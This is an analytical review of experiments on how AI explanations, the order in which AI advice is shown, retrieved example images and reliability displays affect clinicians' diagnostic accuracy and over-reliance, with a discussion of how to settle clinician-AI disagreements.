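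For the same reason, their finding that deferential people were worse at the task without AI warrants caution. Among the public, deferential participants began at 65.8% accuracy and the others at 72.5%. Less skilled people may well rely more on advice, but they are also more likely to miss the few cases where the AI is wrong, which by definition puts them in the deferential group.

Physicians' confidence did match their accuracy better with written reasons (a correlation of 0.49) than without AI (0.08). A doctor who knows when a diagnosis is uncertain can ask a colleague or order a test, but accuracy scores don't measure this benefit. The model also narrowed the gap in accuracy between light and dark skin, from 4.6 to 2.9 points for physicians and by about half for the public. Its developers had trained it to perform similarly on both.

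### Seeing the AI first

In each experiment, half of the participants made a diagnosis, then saw the AI's output and reconsidered. The others saw the output from the start, then reviewed their answer with it hidden. By the end, both groups had seen the same information and were about equally accurate.

The abstract nevertheless reports that seeing the AI first led to worse outcomes when it was wrong. The evidence for this in the results is mainly the share of participants who were deferential. Among the public, this share was on average 8.4 percentage points higher when the AI came first, but the increase was not significant. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 percentage points, in the group given written reasons.

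The 19-point figure is worrying because a doctor in a hurry will often look at the AI's answer first. It is also very imprecise. The 153 physicians were spread over eight combinations of display and order, so each group had about 19 people, and 19 points is roughly four physicians.

The published version has a new title, *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*. Two universities involved in the study have described its findings. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics, gives the same results for the public as the preprint, a gain of about 13% when the advice was right and a loss of about 21% when it was wrong. It also reports that written reasons made physicians who saw them first particularly deferential.

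These accounts differ from the preprint mainly in making the findings sound more certain. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe's MIT article on the study, reports that clinicians did best with the prediction alone and worst with written reasons. The preprint's averages fall in that order, but its test could not rule out chance. Columbia DBMI writes that resistance to wrong advice "scaled directly with real-world clinical experience", but the preprint's evidence for that is a modest difference between students and physicians. Neither account mentions that the physicians were right only 11.5% of the time without AI.

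### Why did written reasons help radiologists but not primary care physicians?

The two results may not conflict. Radiologists gained an estimated 7.2 points from step-by-step reasons compared with a bare answer (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). Primary care physicians lost an estimated 8.1 points, but the interval ran from a loss of 20.7 to a gain of 4.4. A true benefit of three points in both groups would be compatible with both studies.

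If there is a real difference, it most likely comes from how the models worked. In the radiology experiment, GPT-4 produced both the diagnosis and the reasons, and reasoning step by step improved its diagnosis. In the dermatology experiment, a separate image model made the prediction, and GPT-4V then wrote reasons to support it. Those reasons could not improve the prediction, so physicians with and without them had equally accurate advice. This makes the dermatology experiment the better test of whether reasons help the reader.

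The tasks gave readers different evidence to check an explanation against. Each radiology case included images and about 55 words on the patient's history and symptoms, so a radiologist could compare a step in the explanation with the description and look for the finding on the scan. The primary care physicians had one photograph and no history, so they could only check whether the explanation matched the skin in the photograph. Many skin conditions look alike, and a sentence about a red, scaly patch would fit several of them.

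Expertise probably mattered too, though seniority alone doesn't explain much. The radiologists were working in their own specialty. The physicians had practised for an average of six years, but their scores without AI suggest that few could recognise these conditions from a photograph. Both university articles quote Xu's explanation that experts check the AI's reasons against what they already know. That would explain why radiologists gained from good reasons, but it is harder to apply to the physicians, who knew too little about most of these images to check much.

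The radiologists' behavior is also evidence against the idea that the reasons helped because radiologists checked them. They followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasons as without, and faulty reasons did not discourage them from accepting a correct diagnosis. The model's better answers explain at least part of the radiologists' improvement, whether or not anyone examined the reasons. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would have to keep each diagnosis the same and give only some radiologists the reasons for it.

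### The US rule on independent review

Since 2016, US law has exempted some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians must be able to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. This rule only sets a condition for the exemption, although Khanna and colleagues describe US regulation as requiring medical AI to be interpretable. Software that analyses medical images can't qualify, however good its explanations are, which excludes the X-ray, brain-scan and skin models in these experiments. The drug recommendations that the Chinese students received are closer to what the rule was written for, since they drew on written facts about the patient and came with reasons that the students could compare with those facts. Yet when the recommendation was wrong, students who could read the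 reasons chose less accurately than those who couldn't. The students were not qualified doctors, but the result casts doubt on the rule's assumption that clinicians who can review the reasons will rely less on the recommendation.

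## Why do the results differ, and which changes help?

Reviews of the experiments reach different conclusions. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) includes 13 studies of whether explanations changed clinicians' performance. Performance improved in five (38%), stayed the same in six and got worse in two. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) covers only medical images and counts 23 of 34 studies (68%) as positive.

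Study size probably explains part of the gap. Jackson and colleagues excluded studies with fewer than 30 decision-makers. The median study in the imaging review had ten clinicians, and Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight of their 51 studies as having a low risk of bias. A study of six clinicians can find a large effect by chance. Small studies can also miss real effects, and they then count as "no effect" in a tally.

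Results also depend on the mix of right and wrong advice. Jackson and colleagues found three studies in which explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice, and two in which explanations of wrong advice lowered their trust. If explanations simply make people more likely to follow advice, whether an experiment finds that they help can depend on how much of the advice is wrong.

### What is the explanation compared with?

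Ud Din and colleagues accepted comparisons with either clinicians working without AI or clinicians who saw the AI's answer with no explanation. In one of their eight low-risk studies, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans, first alone (82.5% accuracy), then with an AI prediction (87.7%), and finally with the prediction and a heatmap (88.5%). Accuracy with the heatmap was therefore 6 percentage points higher than without AI, but only 0.8 points higher than with the prediction alone.

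| Comparison | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Prediction and heatmap against no AI | 6.0 |
| Prediction alone against no AI | 5.2 |
| Prediction and heatmap against prediction alone | 0.8 |

The prediction accounts for almost all of the heatmap version's gain over no AI, though Ud Din and colleagues list that version among the positive results. The remaining 0.8 points, gained when the heatmap was shown, were not statistically significant and amount to one extra correct scan for every five surgeons. Practice could explain them, since the heatmap always came last. Of the decisions that surgeons changed after seeing the heatmap, 31% were changes for the worse or otherwise incorrect.

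The review describes diagnostic results for two more of the low-risk studies. In one, 45 emergency doctors saw AI predictions with heatmaps during real shifts and did not change their diagnoses. In the other, 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer became less accurate as the explanations became more detailed. So none of these three studies shows an explanation improving on the prediction alone.

Only six studies in the imaging review explicitly tested safety, for example by including wrong predictions, and two of them had positive results. One of the two negative results came from the Italian comparison of SHAP, decision trees and Bayesian networks, in which clinicians accepted 86% of all predictions and at least 72% of the wrong ones. Ud Din and colleagues mistakenly present the 86% as the acceptance rate for deliberately chosen errors.

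### What an average can hide

In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked nine sonographers and a junior obstetrician in England to estimate fetal age from ultrasound images of the head. Each participant judged 65 images without help, then with a model's estimate, and then with the estimate and an explanation, with at least a day between stages. The explanation matched parts of the new image with parts of earlier images of fetuses whose age was known.

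Participants' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the model's estimate, and to 14.3 with the explanation. The second fall was not significant, but the average combines large changes in opposite directions. Six participants improved when they saw explanations, three of them by 5.9 to 7.1 days. Four got worse, two of them by more than four days. One of those two wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought", and stopped looking at its estimates. This hurt the participant's accuracy, because the model's average error was only 9.4 days.

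Nothing the researchers knew about participants beforehand, such as age, experience or attitude to AI, predicted who would benefit from the explanations. But participants who afterwards called the explanations helpful tended to be the ones who had improved. In the sepsis dosing experiment, by contrast, doctors' opinions of the explanation were unrelated to how far they followed the advice.

Some of this variation may be chance. People's errors change from one round to the next even when the screen stays the same, and nobody repeated the task without explanations. The participants were also new to the task, because sonographers normally measure the fetal head instead of judging gestational age by eye. Still, a hospital that looked only at the average would miss anyone whose estimates the explanations made worse. Letting clinicians switch the explanations off seems sensible, because those who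 found them unhelpful tended to gain least.

The study also offers a way to score reliance on estimates, where advice is rarely exactly right or wrong. Participants over-rely if they move towards the model's estimate when their own first estimate was closer to the truth, and under-rely if they don't move when the model's was closer. Reliance was appropriate for 65.8% of images without explanations and 69.2% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. With explanations, under-reliance was more than twice as common as over-reliance.

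### Recording a first judgement

One change to the procedure is to hide the AI's output until the clinician has entered a judgement. In interviews reported in *Nothing works without the doctor*, a large proportion of physicians preferred to finish their own assessment first and then use the system's recommendation to question it.

The evidence that clinicians make better decisions when they form their own judgment before seeing the AI's recommendation is weak. Jackson and colleagues found only one study that tested the order, and its clinicians did better when they saw the recommendation first. In the dermatology experiments, seeing the AI first may have made some participants more deferential, but final accuracy was about the same. These results are compatible because deferring to a model that is more accurate than its users raises their accuracy, even if they have stopped thinking for themselves.

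Committing to an answer could also make a clinician less willing to abandon it. Jackson and colleagues cite two hospital trials in which clinicians rejected recommendations that conflicted with their initial judgement, and patient outcomes did not change. They also cite studies in which clinicians who were less confident in their first decision were more likely to switch to the AI's.

A better reason to record first judgements is that a hospital, like a researcher, needs them to identify disagreements between the clinician and the model. Once the outcomes are known, the hospital can work out how often each was right. Recording them takes a few seconds per case, which busy staff will notice.

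### Retrieving labelled images

An explanation of how the model reached its answer may be inaccurate or hard to read. Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024), in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, tried showing clinicians examples of the suggested diagnosis instead. When the AI named a condition on a chest X-ray, the system retrieved four other X-rays that physicians had labelled with the same condition, so the doctor could compare them with the patient's. These images can't misrepresent the model's reasoning because they don't describe it.

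The researchers tested this on 69 physicians, 25 of them radiologists. Each physician diagnosed 12 X-rays, three with each of four displays. The AI was right about two-thirds of them. The table shows the physicians' accuracy.

| Display | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 24% |
| AI diagnosis only | 64% | 27% |
| AI diagnosis with heatmap | 65% | 25% |
| AI diagnosis with labelled images | 69% | 27% |

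When the AI was right, accuracy was highest with labelled images, but only five points higher than with the diagnosis alone, and the confidence intervals overlap heavily (57% to 81% with the images, 51% to 76% with the diagnosis alone). When the AI was wrong, the images made no difference. Solomon and colleagues give 70% as the overall accuracy with labelled images, but that figure covers only the cases in which the AI was right. Weighted by how often the AI was right, overall accuracy was about 55% with the images and 52% with the diagnosis alone.

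Solomon and colleagues infer that doctors fall back on their own expertise when the AI is wrong, because doctors scored about the same with and without the AI on the X-rays it got wrong. But doctors working alone got only 24% of those X-rays right, so there was little room for over-reliance to lower their scores. The same was true of the primary care physicians in the dermatology experiment.

Another weakness of the design is that it retrieves examples only of the AI's diagnosis. If the AI reports a mass where the doctor suspects fluid, four pictures of masses may look similar enough to be convincing, and the doctor sees no pictures of fluid to compare them with. Retrieving examples of both diagnoses would make the comparison fairer, but the doctor would have to enter a diagnosis first.

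Ud Din and colleagues describe two small tests of related ideas. Ten clinicians became more accurate, and trusted the system more appropriately, when it presented evidence both for and against a diagnosis. In a study of 16 clinicians, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9% with a design that showed similar cases to encourage them to think before accepting an answer. The review describes explanations by example as more promising than heatmaps for this reason. However, the largest study it cites in favour of examples tested 118 non-experts, and the advantages the review describes are in understanding, trust and satisfaction rather than diagnostic accuracy.

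### Showing how the model did on similar cases

A hospital can also tell clinicians how reliable the model has been. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of doing this in an experiment with 272 participants. Showing the model's performance on past cases similar to the current one improved decisions, especially when the model was confident but wrong. Showing its overall accuracy did not help. The abstract does not describe the participants as clinicians, so the result needs testing on hospital staff.

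The finding makes sense because an overall accuracy figure is the same for every patient. If a model is right 85% of the time, doctors have a reason to trust it in every disagreement, including the ones it gets wrong. If they also know that it is right about only 55% of patients with kidney disease, they have a reason to keep their own judgment about such a patient, which a list of feature contributions would not have given them.

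It is hard to find enough similar patients. If the model was right about 14 out of 20, its observed accuracy is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 85%. With 140 right out of 200, the interval narrows to about 63% to 76%. A looser definition of "similar" includes more patients, but their results are less relevant. The software can also match patients only on what is in their records. If nobody has recorded that a patient had a seizure before her lactate test, the software can't look up how the model did with other patients like her.

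There is at least some evidence that this change helps people when the model is wrong, even though participants did not report understanding the system any better. If that holds for clinicians, asking them whether they understand a model would be a poor way to find out whether they can use it well. Adding a clinical interpretation to a SHAP chart moved doctors further towards the advice they were given, but the study did not vary the quality of that advice, so it does not show whether the interpretation helps when the model is wrong.

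### Defer, overrule or ask a colleague?

Whatever the screen shows, clinicians still have to decide what to do when they disagree with the model, and most say they would trust a human. *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In*, a literature review, reports that between 64% and 86% of physicians and trainees in 18 studies favoured relying on the physician's own judgement or consulting a senior colleague. In *German medical students´ views regarding artificial intelligence in medicine*, 82.5% of 833 respondents said they would follow the physician over a well-tested and accurate algorithm, and 8.4% said they would follow the algorithm.

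*The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) examines three procedures that other scholars and official guidelines have proposed. It uses an invented case in which a 75-year-old with a history of bleeding has a small clot in the lung. An AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, but Dr Parker would rather monitor the patient closely without treatment.

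The case for deferring to the AI is that it draws on more data than any doctor can. Pozzi and colleagues object that claims of superior accuracy are often inflated. The system may also lack relevant information, such as the fact that this patient is stable and worried about taking blood thinners again after bad experiences with them. And Dr Parker must be able to give the patient reasons for the treatment.

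The EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to overrule them, which keeps a person in charge. But Pozzi and colleagues complain that the guidelines don't specify when to overrule. A doctor who always overrules the AI gets no benefit from it. As an example of harm from overruling, Pozzi and colleagues cite a theme park accident in which staff overrode a rollercoaster's safety system and five people were seriously injured. They acknowledge that comparable cases with medical AI are poorly documented.

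The philosophers Kempt and Nagel propose that when a doctor and an AI system disagree, the doctor should get a second opinion from another doctor. Two doctors can exchange reasons on equal terms, which a doctor and an AI system cannot do. Pozzi and colleagues reply that a patient with a clot may not have time to wait, and that the second doctor may suggest a third treatment. The rule also doesn't prompt a check when the doctor and the AI make the same mistake.

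The hundred invented cases from the start help to compare the three. The clinician and the model were both right in 60 cases and disagreed in 30, of which the model was right in 20. Always overruling gives 70 correct decisions, and always deferring gives 80. If a second doctor picks the right side in a share *r* of the disagreements, the total is

$$60+30r$$

This exceeds 80 only if *r* is more than two-thirds. A colleague who is right in 70% of the disagreements would bring the total to 81, one more than deferring, but this would take 30 consultations. The colleague may be right less often than that, since disagreements tend to involve harder cases and colleagues often share blind spots. A second opinion would help much more if the model were weaker. The best procedure therefore depends on who is usually right in a disagreement, which can be learned from a record of first judgements.

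Pozzi and colleagues reject any standard procedure. They recommend asking what the disagreement is about, since the doctor and the system may have different evidence, weigh it differently or give priority to different risks. Dr Parker might then settle on a short course of blood thinners. Considering a middle option is more realistic than treating the decision as a choice between two answers, but that option isn't automatically safer, because it carries some of the bleeding risk that worried the patient. The argument also rests on an invented case with no outcome, and a doctor on a busy night may find the approach demanding. A local explanation could help by showing, for instance, that the system had not used the patient's history of bleeding.

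### Does experience correct reliance?

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether clinicians learn when to trust a model by using it and seeing what happens to their patients, in two experiments with 223 physicians. The system gave no explanations, so physicians could discover its mistake only by watching the outcomes.

In the first experiment, 105 physicians each treated 60 fictitious patients. An AI system had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The labels were meaningless, since 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. After each decision, the physician learned whether the patient had recovered.

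Physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. Afterwards, they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the highly sensitive patients and 51 for the others. The correct rating for both groups was 50, the difference between the two recovery rates.

The physicians' choices helped make the labels look right. At those treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with 14 of the 30 others, simply because more of them received the drug. Each physician also left only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show how often such patients recovered without the drug.

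With only 60 patients, the recovery rates of treated patients in the two groups would typically differ by around 14 points by chance alone, so a physician who began with good reason to trust the labels might reasonably need more evidence to stop trusting them. But real clinical work is harder to learn from, because outcomes may take months to appear, patients differ in many ways, and doctors often never hear what happened.

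In the second experiment, the drug did nothing for either group. The physicians again generally trusted the classification and failed to realise that the drug was useless. An earlier study by the same team had found the same pattern among members of the public, so medical training did not solve the problem.

Gurney and colleagues suggest that people learn how much to trust a system through exposure rather than explanation. The physicians had plenty of exposure, but they had to count recoveries in their heads. A running table of recoveries with and without the drug would have made the mistake much easier to see, as long as the physicians left enough patients in each group untreated.

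Training could provide similar evidence before a clinician starts using a tool. *Physicians' required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings*, a systematic review, includes a call to train physicians in managing disagreements with AI. *Do as AI say* proposes a set of test cases chosen to show a system's strengths and weaknesses, but acknowledges that how to design such a set is an open question. Because the answers would be known, clinicians could see the model fail without harming a patient. Yet none of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed gave clinicians feedback on their performance, and only one tracked how their use of the AI changed over time.
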